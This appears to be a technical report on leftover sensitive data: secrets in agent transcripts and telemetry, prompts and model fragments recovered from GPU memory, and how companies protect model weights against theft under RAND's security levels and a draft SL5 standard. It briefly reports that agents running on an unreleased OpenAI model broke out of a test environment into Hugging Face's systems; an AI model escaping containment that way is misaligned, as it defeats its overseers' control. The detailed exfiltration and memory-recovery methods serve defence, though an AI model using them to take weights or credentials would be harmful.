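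Claude Code pauses its 30-day clean-up if it can't safely work out the retention period, for instance because a settings file is damaged. A separate command immediately deletes one project's transcripts but leaves heap snapshots in place. According to Anthropic, a heap snapshot contains the full conversation and any credentials the program held.

A company that runs agents on its own servers may also collect telemetry from them. This telemetry can store the same secret many times, because an agent normally sends the model the whole conversation so far with each call. If an agent makes 50 calls in a session and reads a token from a file after the fifth, the token is in the input to the remaining 45. Telemetry that records all inputs and tool results then holds 46 copies of the token, and the transcript holds at least one more. There are fewer copies if the agent shortens the conversation along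 the way.

OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for telemetry, recommends against recording instructions, messages, model outputs, tool arguments and tool results by default. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes recording them optional. Otherwise, the telemetry includes only details such as the model's name, the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and the type of any error. The document gives three reasons: the cost of storing so much text, legal requirements, and the need for different access rules for users' data and operational data. For live systems that need the content, it recommends storing the text separately and putting only a reference to it in the telemetry.

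These are recommendations to the people who write telemetry software. Developers can still turn on full recording, and they have good reason to when an agent misbehaves, because the details that OpenTelemetry leaves out by default explain what the agent was trying to do.

### Oversight and data minimization

The records most useful for overseeing an agent are also the most likely to contain secrets. If a record shows only that an agent ran a command at a certain time, a reviewer can't tell whether the agent listed files or deleted a database. The reviewer needs the command and its output, either of which may include a password.

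Investigators also need these records. Hugging Face used its logs to reconstruct an intrusion in July 2026, but Microsoft no longer had the logs that might have shown who took its signing key. If the theft happened in 2021, as Microsoft believes, logs kept for 30 days would have been deleted long before anyone noticed the theft.

Users also like to keep their records. The programmer Simon Willison had 379 megabytes of Claude Code transcripts on his computer in October 2025. He called the deletion of transcripts after 30 days a "nasty default behavior" and explained how to postpone it for 274 years (Willison, 2025). Vaughan advises against deleting Codex transcripts in most cases because they help in investigations. But a company that keeps every transcript builds up a searchable collection of nearly every secret its agents have read, and someone who breaks into that collection doesn't need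 to break into the systems those secrets protect.

Part of this conflict is avoidable, because an investigator usually needs to know only which credential the agent used, when, for what and on whose behalf, not the secret itself. The four common remedies differ in how well they preserve that information while removing the secret.

**Redaction at source** means removing a secret from a record before the record leaves the program that creates it. It is the most valuable remedy because it happens before copies reach indexes, archives and vendors. Software that issues a credential has its exact value and can replace it in records with a label, such as "deployment token 7", so that investigators can still follow the credential's use.

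It fails for secrets that have changed form, as in the tj-actions logs, and for secrets the software doesn't know about, such as a password an agent finds in a file. Scanners catch some of these but, as with crash dumps, tend to miss ordinary passwords. A program can avoid the problem by logging only a fixed list of harmless fields. This works well for web requests but less well for agents, whose commands and outputs can contain any text, so it also helps to stop agents from reading credential files. Anthropic recommends doing this with permission rules.

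**Separate access** means keeping full transcripts apart from everyday telemetry. An engineer who wants to know why an agent is slow needs timings and error codes. The company can share these widely and let only a few investigators open the conversations. Fewer people and programs can then read the secrets in the transcripts, although just as many secrets are stored. This separation is much harder to arrange on a developer's laptop, where any program running under the developer's account, including another agent, can normally open the transcripts.

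**Short retention** works best when a company applies different periods to different parts of the record. It could delete a session's text after a few weeks but keep a summary of the time, tool, credential label and result for several years. The company would then lose only some of the evidence about intrusions it discovers late. Deletion has to cover the search index, the archive and the vendor's copy as well as the original. It does nothing against a thief who reads the log on the first day, so it can't replace credentials that expire quickly. If a secret has already leaked into a log, GitHub advises deleting the log and replacing the secret.

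**Encryption** protects logs on a stolen disk or in a misplaced backup. It gives less protection against someone who breaks into the search system, which has to decrypt the text to search it. If each session has its own key, a company can also erase one session by destroying its key, a method called cryptographic erase. This works even in archives that are slow or expensive to edit, but the company still has to delete any search index built from the decrypted text.

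## Models and prompts left in GPU memory

Deleting an agent's transcript removes the text of a session, but the machine that ran the model may still hold the session in numerical form. To produce each word, a language model reads its weights and its stored results from the conversation so far. Both are usually in GPU memory, which can therefore hold a complete model and its users' prompts. The operating system clears a page of main memory before giving it to another program, but it doesn't manage the GPU's separate memory.

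### What each kind of GPU memory holds

A GPU divides its work among many compute units, each with its own memory. GPU makers name these parts differently, so the table uses the terms in *LeftoverLocals* (2024), a report on leftover GPU data by the security company Trail of Bits.

| Memory | Who shares it | What it holds while a language model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Global memory | All compute units | The weights, stored results for each conversation and larger intermediate results |
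| Local memory, which NVIDIA calls shared memory | The threads of one compute unit | Small pieces of the weights and of the data the unit is multiplying with them |
| Registers | One thread | The numbers in the current calculation |

Global memory is the largest, at many gigabytes on a server GPU. Local memory typically has 16 to 64 kilobytes per compute unit, but it is much faster, so programmers copy numbers there that a program uses repeatedly. If a program runs out of registers, the GPU puts the overflow in global memory.

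The stored results come from attention, the step in which a model relates each token, or piece of text, to the ones before it. For each token, every layer computes a key, used to calculate how relevant the token is to later ones, and a value, the information those later tokens receive from it. Keys and values don't change as the conversation continues, so the software stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them for every new token.

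The KV cache can be very large. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) measured it for three models of about 7 billion parameters. LLaMA 7B needed 8 gigabytes for 16,000 tokens, or about half a megabyte per token, so a password that the model splits into ten tokens would take up about 5 megabytes. Qwen2.5-7B needed about a ninth as much per token and fitted 64,000 tokens into 3.5 gigabytes. Mistral 7B's cache keeps only the most recent 4,095 tokens, so it stopped growing at about half a gigabyte. With the longest prompt, Qwen's peak memory use beyond the weights was 31% larger than its cache, presumably because memory also held intermediate results.

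### Who has to clear it

The GPU maker's driver handles much of what an operating system handles for main memory. In *CUDA Leaks*, Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani (2013) pointed out that NVIDIA's driver was responsible for keeping programs out of each other's GPU memory, but outsiders couldn't inspect its code. NVIDIA published detailed advice on using the memory quickly but didn't say whether the driver zeroed it after a program released it. The researchers suspected that GPU makers were trading security for speed.

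Who should clear the memory depends on who uses it next. If two programs take turns on one GPU, the driver or the hardware has to do it. If a cloud company reassigns a whole GPU from one customer's virtual machine to another's, the company has to make sure the memory is cleared first. But if one program answers requests from thousands of users, as in most AI services, the software that runs the model has to clear it, because only that software can tell when one user's data replaces another's. The driver and the cloud company can't.

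vLLM reserves one large buffer for attention keys and values and divides it into blocks, typically of 16 tokens each, according to *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026). It indexes finished blocks instead of clearing them, so that a later request that begins with the same text can reuse them. When it needs space, it overwrites the blocks that have gone unused for longest. On a quiet server, a finished conversation can therefore stay in GPU memory for a long time.

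### Early studies

Di Pietro and colleagues used only ordinary GPU code to find leftover data in the shared memory, global memory and registers of two generations of NVIDIA GPUs. In one test, they recovered the key and the original text from a program that used the GPU for encryption.

A 2014 study used data left in GPU memory to work out which websites somebody had visited. The researchers compared the mix of byte values in that data with profiles of known sites rather than reconstructing the pages, so they could identify only sites they had already profiled.

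Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2016), in *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management*, recovered readable data left by four common programs: the Chrome browser, Adobe Reader, the image editor GIMP and the mathematics package Matlab. Chrome left parts of its address bar, tabs and pages, including an account name and the titles of emails. They also found leftover data on a virtualized system like those cloud companies use. When a customer shuts down a virtual machine, the physical GPU stays powered and keeps its contents, which the next customer could read. According to the paper, no major GPU maker had released a fix by then.

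A later review, *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (2018), describes cases in which a new program could receive everything an earlier one had left in global memory, even across different users and login sessions. One proposed remedy was a companion program that erases the memory if the main program ends abruptly.

These results are about a decade old, so they are weak evidence about current drivers. But they show that researchers had warned GPU makers about leftover data long before language models became widespread.

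### LeftoverLocals

Trail of Bits tested 11 devices with GPUs from seven makers. On devices from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, one program could read what another had left in the GPU's local memory, even if the programs belonged to different users or ran in separate containers. The reading program needed no permission except to run code on the GPU, but it had to be running on the same machine at the same time as the other program.

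The main demonstration used an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a large desktop GPU. It has 84 compute units with 64 kilobytes of local memory each, so every call to the GPU could expose up to 5.5 megabytes. The researchers used the program llama.cpp to run the freely available model WizardLM in its 7-billion-parameter version. Each of the model's roughly 33 layers needs a GPU call, so one query could expose up to about 181 megabytes.

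About 80 megabytes of this was weights. Even compressed to five bits per weight, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up more than 4 gigabytes, so the leak exposed less than 2% of it per query. This was enough to tell which public model the user was running, and the researchers could then download a complete copy. To work out the next word of the response, they needed both the public weights and the input to the model's last layer, which is only about 4 kilobytes and fitted entirely in local memory.

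In this way they reconstructed another user's chat responses almost in full. Some words were missing or appeared twice, and some were wrong but related to the correct word, such as the name of a different technology company. They didn't recover a whole model, and Trail of Bits wrote that the leaked data wasn't enough to do so.

The test had two limitations. The researchers replaced one of llama.cpp's multiplication routines with their own because the original didn't use local memory in the usual optimized way. They thought the method would also have worked with the original routine, using more complicated mathematics, but didn't demonstrate it. The method also depended on a public copy of the model. If a company had kept its weights secret, the method would have recovered fragments of them but couldn't have turned the other leaked data into text.

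Trail of Bits thought large cloud companies were probably not exposed, because they rarely let customers share a GPU and tend to divide its hardware physically when they do. It couldn't confirm this from public documents. But it observed the leak on Linux servers with several users, a setup many universities and smaller companies use to share their GPUs.

### Where the fixes stand

Trail of Bits reported the problem in September 2023 and published it in January 2024. The table shows what is known about each GPU maker. The information on all but AMD dates from early 2024, when *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) presented the findings in a paper.

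| Maker | Affected? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Yes | Optional protective mode, available in stages since May 2024 |
| Apple | Yes | Fixes in its A17 and M3 chips; a MacBook Air with an M2 chip was still affected in January 2024 |
| Qualcomm | Yes | Firmware update for some devices |
| Imagination | Some devices, according to Google | Fix released to customers in December 2023 |
| NVIDIA and Arm | No, according to the makers | None needed |
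| Intel | Not in the tests | No reply |

AMD's fix is a new mode that an administrator has to turn on. According to AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, a security notice last revised in July 2025, the mode stops programs from running on the GPU in parallel and clears registers between them. AMD expects it to slow down machines that would otherwise run several programs at once. The notice lists updates for AMD's main data-centre GPUs, including the MI300X, but Windows updates for some older desktop cards were not due until October 2025. Because the mode is off by default, an AMD machine with the latest driver may still leak, and a user who can't see the administrator's settings has no easy way to find out.

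Clearing local memory is also easy to get wrong. One open-source driver for AMD GPUs already cleared it, but as a separate job after each program, so another program could run before that job and read the data. Trail of Bits argued that the GPU has to run a program and clear its local memory in one uninterrupted step. Programmers can instead clear the memory in their own GPU code, but a compiler may delete that code, as it may with code that clears main memory. Most GPU code is also in libraries that the people who run models never edit.

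Trail of Bits found only zeros in the local memory of NVIDIA GPUs, which run much of the world's AI. Its tests didn't cover global memory, which holds a model's full weights and KV cache.

### Stored prompts

Anyone who has both a KV cache and the model's weights can turn the cache back into text, even though the cache itself isn't readable. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) explains that each entry corresponds directly to one token of the user's input, whereas a model's deeper results blend many tokens together. Anyone can get an open model's weights. The company that runs a closed model also has its weights, but an outsider who obtained only the cache would lack the weights this method needs.

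Scrambling the cache may not be enough to protect prompts. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) tested KV-Cloak, a published scheme for protecting caches, with eleven public models and 3,000 user prompts of up to 767 tokens. The researchers recovered all the tokens in every prompt and separately tested how well they could put the tokens back in order. The result applies only to this scheme. Ordinary encryption with a well-protected key doesn't have this weakness.

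AI services keep KV caches after answering because many requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions or the earlier part of a conversation. Reusing the stored keys and values is faster and cheaper than processing that text again. GPU memory is expensive, so services also move caches to main memory or disks. *Shadow in the Cache* notes that these places may be less secure than where the model runs.

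Companies publish how long they keep these caches. In late 2025, Anthropic's documentation gave a default of five minutes after the last use, or an hour for customers who paid more. OpenAI's gave a maximum of one hour in GPU memory, and for some models up to 24 hours by moving keys and values to storage on the GPU machines. Both companies may have changed these periods since. The periods cover how long the service may reuse a cache, and it may not overwrite the data when they end.

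Some agent software can return a task to an earlier step after a mistake. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026) is about KV caches that survive this reversal, and it notes that llama.cpp's server keeps them between requests. If an agent reads a credential by mistake and the software undoes that step, the credential may be gone from the agent's history but still be in the cache.

### Deleted conversations on phones and laptops

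People who run a model on their own device avoid sending their prompts to a company, but the device may keep them. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) examines Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, three popular programs for running models on desktop computers. These programs leave traces on disk and in memory, including histories of users' prompts.

Many phone apps remove a chat's text from disk when the user deletes the chat. *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*, by Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues, examines what remains in memory. They built a tool, ORISA, to help police investigate suspects who plan crimes with a model on their phone and then delete the conversation. A leading security conference accepted the work in March 2026, according to Oygenblik's *ORISA Accepted to IEEE SP 2026*.

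ORISA needs an image of the app's memory and a copy of the app's files, which include the model. It produces the text of the deleted conversation and a working session that continues where the conversation ended, so an investigator can ask the model more questions. The researchers tested ten Android apps on one type of phone. In each app they used three small models, the largest with about 2 billion parameters, and two context window settings (the amount of text the model can consider at once), for a total of 60 combinations. They filled each conversation with invented project notes, deleted it in the app and captured the memory.

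In all 60 cases, ORISA recovered everything that was still in the context window. It also recovered some older text that the model could no longer use, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for how much. Its results table gives averages of 38% of the older tokens and 33% of the older keys and values. Its abstract gives 33% and 39%, but in the results 39% is the average for a single app.

The researchers then gave the restored sessions a larger context window and asked them to list the notes. The sessions listed an average of 46 correctly, although only 27 had been in the original window. In a separate test with 450 questions, the restored sessions gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers as the originals, and the same number of invented answers, 26. An investigator therefore can't assume the suspect wrote everything a restored session produces, and the recovered text is better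 evidence.

Access is the main limit. The app must still be running, and the researchers had full administrator rights on the phone they used. They expect police to get similar access with commercial tools and undisclosed security flaws. They captured the memory after deleting the chat but didn't measure how long the data would last in normal use. A new conversation in the same app can overwrite it. The context windows were also only 256 and 512 tokens. Most current apps allow far more, so a typical chat might fit completely inside the window.

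### Recovering whole models

In two studies, forensic researchers recovered complete models from memory. They wanted to be able to examine a model after a failure, such as a self-driving car misreading a sign. A copy of the original model may be no use, because some devices keep training their models after delivery, and an attacker may have tampered with the model since.

*AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) introduced a tool that takes complete images of a machine's main memory and GPU memory and produces a working copy of the model. It needs both because the weights in GPU memory are long runs of numbers, and only main memory shows where one layer ends and the next begins. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) extended the recovery to the model's code. Developers often modify a public model's code, and the weights alone are then not enough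 to run the model.

| | AI Psychiatry (2024) | Zen (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 30: five designs, each in six software versions | 21: seven public models and 14 modified ones |
| Largest model | 94.6 million weights | 8.0 billion weights (Llama 3) |
| Hardware | One desktop GPU | One workstation GPU |
| Also needs | Knowledge of the software that ran the model | A library of known public models |
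| Result | Recovered and ran all 30 | Recovered and ran all 21 |

In the first study, each recovered model had exactly the same accuracy as the original. The researchers also planted hidden triggers in models that read traffic signs, so that the models misclassified any sign carrying a trigger. A test that examines a model's internals found every trigger in the recovered copies, along with four false alarms, while a standard test that only observes a model's answers found none. Recovery took between about a minute and six hours, depending more on the software than on the model's size.

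In the second study, 13 of the 14 modified models wouldn't run without the recovered code. Zen also identified the public model behind each of them, even where developers had changed 83% of the relevant functions. This could help a company show that somebody has breached its model's licence. The evidence that the copies work is weaker for the largest models. For Llama, the researchers had no test data with known answers, so they read the output for 100 text samples and checked that it made sense.

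Both tools read models that were still loaded when the researchers captured the memory, and the 2024 tool is designed to ignore data that the program has released. The studies therefore show what someone can get from a memory image of a running machine, but not whether a model remains in memory after its program ends.

### From test machines to frontier systems

Frontier models differ from the tested ones in several ways. Some of these differences would stop or seriously hinder a thief, and no published study has tested the others.

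Getting the memory image is difficult. The researchers could copy all of the memory because they owned their test machines. A thief with enough access to do this on a company's inference servers could probably copy the weights file directly. Recovery tools matter more when someone has the image but no access to the machine, for instance because an engineer stored a GPU crash dump somewhere less secure.

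Encrypted memory is another obstacle. Both studies assume the investigator can read the memory, which confidential computing is designed to prevent. The researchers note that the 2024 tool would still work on a readable memory image from a protected machine, but they didn't show how anyone could get one.

A third obstacle applies to leaks between programs that share a GPU, as in LeftoverLocals. A large model usually takes up whole GPUs, so no other customer is on the same chip to read what it leaves behind. This protection disappears if the operator lets other code run there, such as a small model from another team or a program written by an agent.

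Whether a model's size protects it is mostly untested. A model with 800 gigabytes of weights needs at least ten GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, and every GPU holds only part of it. Neither study used more than one GPU, so nobody has shown publicly whether a tool can reassemble a model from many partial memory images. The largest model recovered in the later study was about 85 times the size of the largest in the earlier one, which is a reason not to rely on size as a defence. Capturing a model during training is harder because its weights change at every step, and the images would all have to come from the same moment.

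Private software offers partial protection because the tools depend on how common frameworks such as PyTorch arrange a model in memory. According to the 2024 study, supporting another version of the same framework took only three to five new descriptions of data structures. Supporting a framework that a company has written for itself would take far more work, and neither study covered that case. Keeping the software secret would slow down an outsider but not an employee who knows it.

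The most important question these studies leave open about leftover data is whether a current data-centre GPU still holds a model's weights when the next program starts. The early studies found data in global memory after programs had ended, but on GPUs that are now more than ten years old. Trail of Bits tested newer GPUs, but only their local memory, which is too small for a model. An operator can test its own machines by filling global memory with a known pattern, ending the program and checking what the next one can read.

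## What leftover data means for protecting model weights

Someone who finds a model's weights left in GPU memory by an earlier program still has to copy them elsewhere, and their size makes this slow. A model with one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, takes up 1 terabyte if each is stored in one byte. A 40-character access token takes up 40 bytes, so the weights are 25 billion times larger. At 1 megabyte per second, sending the weights takes about 11.6 days, while sending the token takes less than a thousandth of a second.

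These figures are only an illustration, but even a model a tenth of the size would be 2.5 billion times larger than the token. An egress limit can therefore make stealing the weights take weeks or years, during which someone may notice. An egress limit can't slow the theft of a token that much without also stopping nearly all useful traffic.

For the same reason, small leftover fragments matter much less for weights. The 7 kilobytes that Chow and colleagues still found on a server after four weeks would be less than a hundred-millionth of this model. But a full dump of one GPU could hold up to 8% of the model, which would need at least 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

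*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar contrast between weights and the techniques developers use to build better models. A company can keep weights on a few secured servers, but a technique can leak through a conversation or a screen visible to a visitor. A credential is as easy to take as a technique, but its owner can revoke it.

### Where copies of the weights arise

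Training and running a model creates many complete or nearly complete copies of the weights.

| Copy | Why it exists | How much of the model it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Training can resume from them after a failure | All of it, often with extra data for training |
| Research copies | Staff compress the model, train it further or study it | All or nearly all of it |
| Local caches | A server can restart without fetching the weights again | The part that the server runs |
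| Main memory | The weights pass through it on the way to the GPUs | The same part, if the system hasn't reused the space |
| GPU memory | The GPUs need the weights to run the model | One share per GPU |
| Dumps and snapshots | Engineers investigate a fault, or a machine resumes later | Up to everything in the memory saved |
| Backups and retired drives | The company guards against loss, or replaces old equipment | Whatever the original drive held |

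Copies of the weights add up quickly. A training run that lasts 100 days and saves a checkpoint every day leaves 100 copies if none are deleted. If the company then runs the finished model on 50 groups of servers, and each group keeps the weights on local drives, in main memory and in GPU memory, that adds 150 copies, of which only the 50 in GPU memory are in use. A real company would probably delete many of the checkpoints, but it may have good reasons to keep some, such as finding out when in training a model developed an unwanted behavior.

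A company has to start by finding all the copies of its model weights, because it can only protect the ones it knows about. Strict access rules on the main store don't protect a checkpoint on a server that a researcher stopped using last year. The next step is to delete unneeded copies, which, unlike guarding them, doesn't require ongoing work.

The size of the weights also makes leftover copies easier to find. Few files on a company's network are hundreds of gigabytes, so a search for very large files should find most forgotten checkpoints. A search for exact matches would miss more of them, because compressing a model to fewer bits per weight changes the whole file, and further training changes many of the numbers while leaving a model that may be just as valuable. Backups and memory dumps also store the weights in other formats and under other names, and a large model may be split into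 many smaller files.

### OpenAI's checkpoints

In July 2026, OpenAI had to track down copies of its models quickly after agents running on an unreleased model broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The company reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work that used this family of models and locked down the weights. On 29 July it shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic and which it had missed at first.

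OpenAI also moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from where researchers had kept them, and began encrypting the checkpoints under new keys. It had stopped all training and use of the main model involved, and of models derived from it, on 25 July.

OpenAI took these steps because of what the model had done, not because somebody had stolen the weights. Even with a strong reason to find every copy, the company took six more days to deal with one that was running. A running model uses GPUs and answers requests, so it leaves signs of activity. An unused checkpoint on a drive leaves far fewer, and a company has less reason to look for it when there is no emergency.

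After rekeying, someone who had obtained an old key can't use it to open the newly encrypted checkpoints. If the company also destroys every copy of the old key, any forgotten checkpoints encrypted with it become unreadable, as in cryptographic erase. Rekeying doesn't protect copies that a program has already decrypted, such as weights in main memory or in a GPU dump.

### RAND's five security levels

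Later work on this subject builds on the framework in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organization RAND (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The report lists 38 attack vectors, or ways someone could steal weights, and defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it requires for stored weights |
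|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Keep weights inside the company and encrypt them as far as practical |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Keep them only on servers, and prevent or search for copies that break the rules |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and malicious insiders | Keep them in a few central places, where staff can't make copies on their own |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Keep them on separate machines, with hardware limits on outgoing data |
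| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keep them on an isolated network or in special devices that can't output them |

Each level includes the requirements of the ones below it. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach for any company and expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to achieve it.

One of the 38 vectors is additional, less secure copies of the weights. RAND's examples are backups, checkpoints left over from training, and a copy that a researcher meant to be temporary. RAND warns that such a copy can let a thief take the weights even if the company's security is otherwise comprehensive, and it calls centralizing the copies a prerequisite for many other controls.

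None of the supporting cases involves model weights. In one, attackers took Uber's user data from backups in a less secure environment. In another, a thief stole a laptop on which a US government employee had records of 17.5 million veterans and service members. These cases show how easily organizations lose control of copies, but they may overstate the risk for weights, because a very large model is harder to fit on a laptop than a database is.

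RAND covers other kinds of leftover data under other vectors. It notes that the NotPetya malware spread by taking passwords from the main memory of infected machines. It also lists the recovery of encryption keys from cooled memory chips, and the LeftoverLocals flaw in GPUs. It describes storage devices discarded without being wiped as an easy, low-risk opportunity for an attacker. None of the 38 vectors is specifically about crash dumps, swap or logs. These kinds of data fit under "additional copies" or "exposed credentials", but a security team working through the list item by item could overlook them.

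Crash dumps are especially hard to reconcile with SL3. At that level, RAND would have several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy of the weights, and would let no more than 20 people make one. Even authorized staff would work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. A GPU that writes its memory to a file after a fault creates a full or partial copy without anyone's approval. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging and for studying how models work don't meet the SL3 rules, because they give their users full access to the weights.

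### How low an egress limit has to be

RAND suggests several limits on outgoing data as examples rather than fixed rules. The table applies them to the 1-terabyte model. The third column assumes that a thief needs only a tenth of that data.

| Limit | Time to take 1 terabyte | Time to take 100 gigabytes | Time to take a 40-byte token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second (for comparison) | 11.6 days | 1.2 days | Under 0.001 seconds |
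| 400 kilobytes per hour (SL3) | 285 years | 29 years | 0.4 seconds |
| 5% of the weights per year (SL4) | 20 years | 2 years | 0.03 seconds |
| 50 gigabytes per month (SL5) | 20 months | 2 months | No delay from the limit, but people review whatever leaves |

The third column matters because a thief may not need the whole file. Models often still perform well with each weight cut to 4 bits, which would halve the size of this one. Many large models are also divided into "experts", only a few of which process any one piece of text. RAND thinks that even a quarter of such a model's weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than they look.

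Some of RAND's example limits don't fit a model of this size. For SL3, RAND suggests a total limit of 1% of the weights per year for staff who run their own code on them. It also suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte per month for each approved researcher, with up to 50 accounts. If all 50 used their full quotas, 600 gigabytes would leave each year, or 60% of the model. The quotas fit within the 1% limit only for a model of 60 terabytes or more. The SL5 limit also lets out 12 times as much of this model as the SL4 limit, so at SL5 the reviewers have to provide most of the protection.

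RAND's experts disagreed sharply about egress limits. Some considered them extremely useful and thought they would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm that work. Both groups could be right about different systems. Under the SL4 limit, the machines holding one copy of the 1-terabyte model could send out about 1,600 bytes per second. At roughly four bytes per token of text, that is 400 tokens per second, enough for 40 users who each receive ten. That is far too little for a company selling a chatbot to millions of people, but it might be enough for a research team that mostly needs test scores and short answers.

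Egress limits also depend on models staying large. RAND notes that limiting the rate of outgoing data might no longer work if a much smaller model became dangerous enough to need protection.

### The draft SL5 standard

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of the requirements for the highest level, SL5. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that consulted former government officials and security staff from AI companies. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so the draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chips. It is meant to protect against attackers comparable to 1,000 skilled people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

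The design places one protected network inside another. The outer network has no connection to the internet. Within it, "Weight Enclaves" hold the most sensitive models and the systems that need direct access to their weights, such as those that train or run the models. Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively.

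Research code that AI models write runs in confined environments outside the enclaves, so an agent's program doesn't run on a GPU that a protected model has just used. This removes one of the risks of leftover data in GPU memory, provided that the company clears any GPU it moves between the two areas.

Each enclave has a hardware limit on how fast data can leave it. Thiergart and colleagues want this limit to make stealing the weights impractical even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the attempt. They haven't chosen a figure, because the right one depends on the size of the model and on the attacker. They suggest that companies reduce outgoing traffic by processing results inside the enclave, for example by sending out a model's answer without its reasoning.

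The limit would also keep most leftover copies inside the enclave. At 1,600 bytes per second, a dump of one 80-gigabyte GPU would take more than a year and a half to send out. Engineers would have to examine the dump inside the enclave, without the interactive tools they normally use, or send out a short summary of the fault. The summary could still contain a credential, but an outsider could not use it if it worked only on systems inside an isolated network.

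Isolation also creates a new kind of copy. The draft requires a company to use encrypted physical media to move more data than the limit allows, such as a whole model. Each transfer of a model puts a complete set of weights on a portable device, which somebody has to track and eventually erase. Encryption makes this manageable, because the company can destroy the key instead of trying to overwrite a flash drive.

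The draft contains no requirements on crash dumps or on erasing storage media, but Thiergart and colleagues don't present it as complete. They expect companies to apply most of the controls in existing high-security standards too, and plan to map those controls in later versions. Changing dump settings also takes only minutes, so a document about preparations that take years would naturally leave them out.

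### Confidential computing on AI chips

A company can encrypt weights on a disk or while sending them over a network, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to compute with them. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted copy inside a hardware boundary that the rest of the machine can't cross. Thiergart and colleagues describe how this should work for accelerators, the GPUs and similar chips that run AI models inside a server called the "host".

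1. The accelerator proves that it is genuine and runs approved firmware, using a key that the manufacturer built into it.
2. The owner of the weights sends them in encrypted form. The host passes them on but can't read them.
3. The accelerator blocks the host's access to the part of its memory that will hold the weights, and then decrypts them.
4. It runs only signed code on the weights, and encrypts whatever it sends to other accelerators.
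5. It encrypts its results before it lets the host read them.

In such a system, whether a leftover copy is readable depends on where it is.

| Place | State of the weights |
|---|---|
| Disks, backups and network traffic | Encrypted |
| The host's main memory, swap and crash dumps | Encrypted |
| Links between accelerators | Encrypted |
| The accelerator's memory and computing cores | Readable during computation |

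The second row shows the main protection against leftover data. Someone who finds weights in the host's cached files, swap or dumps still needs the key to read them.

The protected code can still expose the weights, for example by writing the accelerator's memory to a file after a crash. RAND therefore sets conditions on how companies use the technology. The key should be created inside the protected hardware and never leave it. The hardware should run only code that the company has specified and audited in advance, and that code should output only the model's response. An ordinary GPU dump would break this last rule, so operators who follow it have to turn off such dumps or limit them to details of the error.

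This makes faults harder to investigate. Engineers could often get around this by running the same software with random numbers in place of the real weights, since many crashes depend on the size and layout of the data rather than its values. A fault that appears only with the real weights would be harder to solve.

Commercial accelerators don't yet offer everything in this design. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area in the host's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code, so a weakness in that processor could expose the weights. An attacker might also leak data by combining approved operations that are harmless individually. To prevent this, designers could make the chip accept only approved sequences of operations, or merge operations into larger units and check each unit as a whole.

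Chip makers also exclude physical attacks from what their products are meant to withstand. Thiergart and colleagues want future accelerators to resist someone who opens the equipment to reach the computing cores or the memory, where the data is readable. They also want the links between chips to be encrypted, so that nobody can read the data by tapping them. The exclusion may be acceptable for a company that owns its data centre and guards it well. It is a bigger concern for a company that rents machines in someone else's data centre, because the operator may be the party it wants to guard against.

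Confidential computing also doesn't guarantee that a chip clears its memory after a job. Thiergart and colleagues mention zeroing memory only as a possible response to detected tampering, not as a routine requirement. They want companies to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the host can't read protected memory. Checking what the next program can read would be a sensible addition.

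In 2024, RAND reported that its experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, though it wasn't yet ready for everyday use on GPUs. The technology has since advanced, but the 2026 draft still lists the lack of protection against physical attacks as a gap.

### Leftover weights and leftover credentials

Leftover data is probably a minor route to a model's weights, because a dishonest employee or a hacker with a stolen login can copy the original file, which is complete and ready to use. Researchers have rebuilt whole models from memory images, but only on machines they fully controlled. RAND's experts disagreed about many threats but generally agreed that insiders were a significant one.

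The known leaks support the same conclusion. RAND counts one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta and Mistral, which had both already given copies to outsiders. No theft of a leading model's weights from freed memory, swap or a crash dump is publicly known. That is only weak evidence of safety, since many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

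A thief who finds a leftover credential, such as a token in an old log or container image, may be able to use it to enter the storage where a company keeps its weights, while appearing to be a legitimate user. The thief doesn't have to reassemble any data or control the machine that left the token behind. RAND makes a similar point about side channels, which leak data through things like a chip's power use or electrical signals. Many experts think side channels are too slow to leak a full set of weights, but they can leak the key that decrypts the weights.

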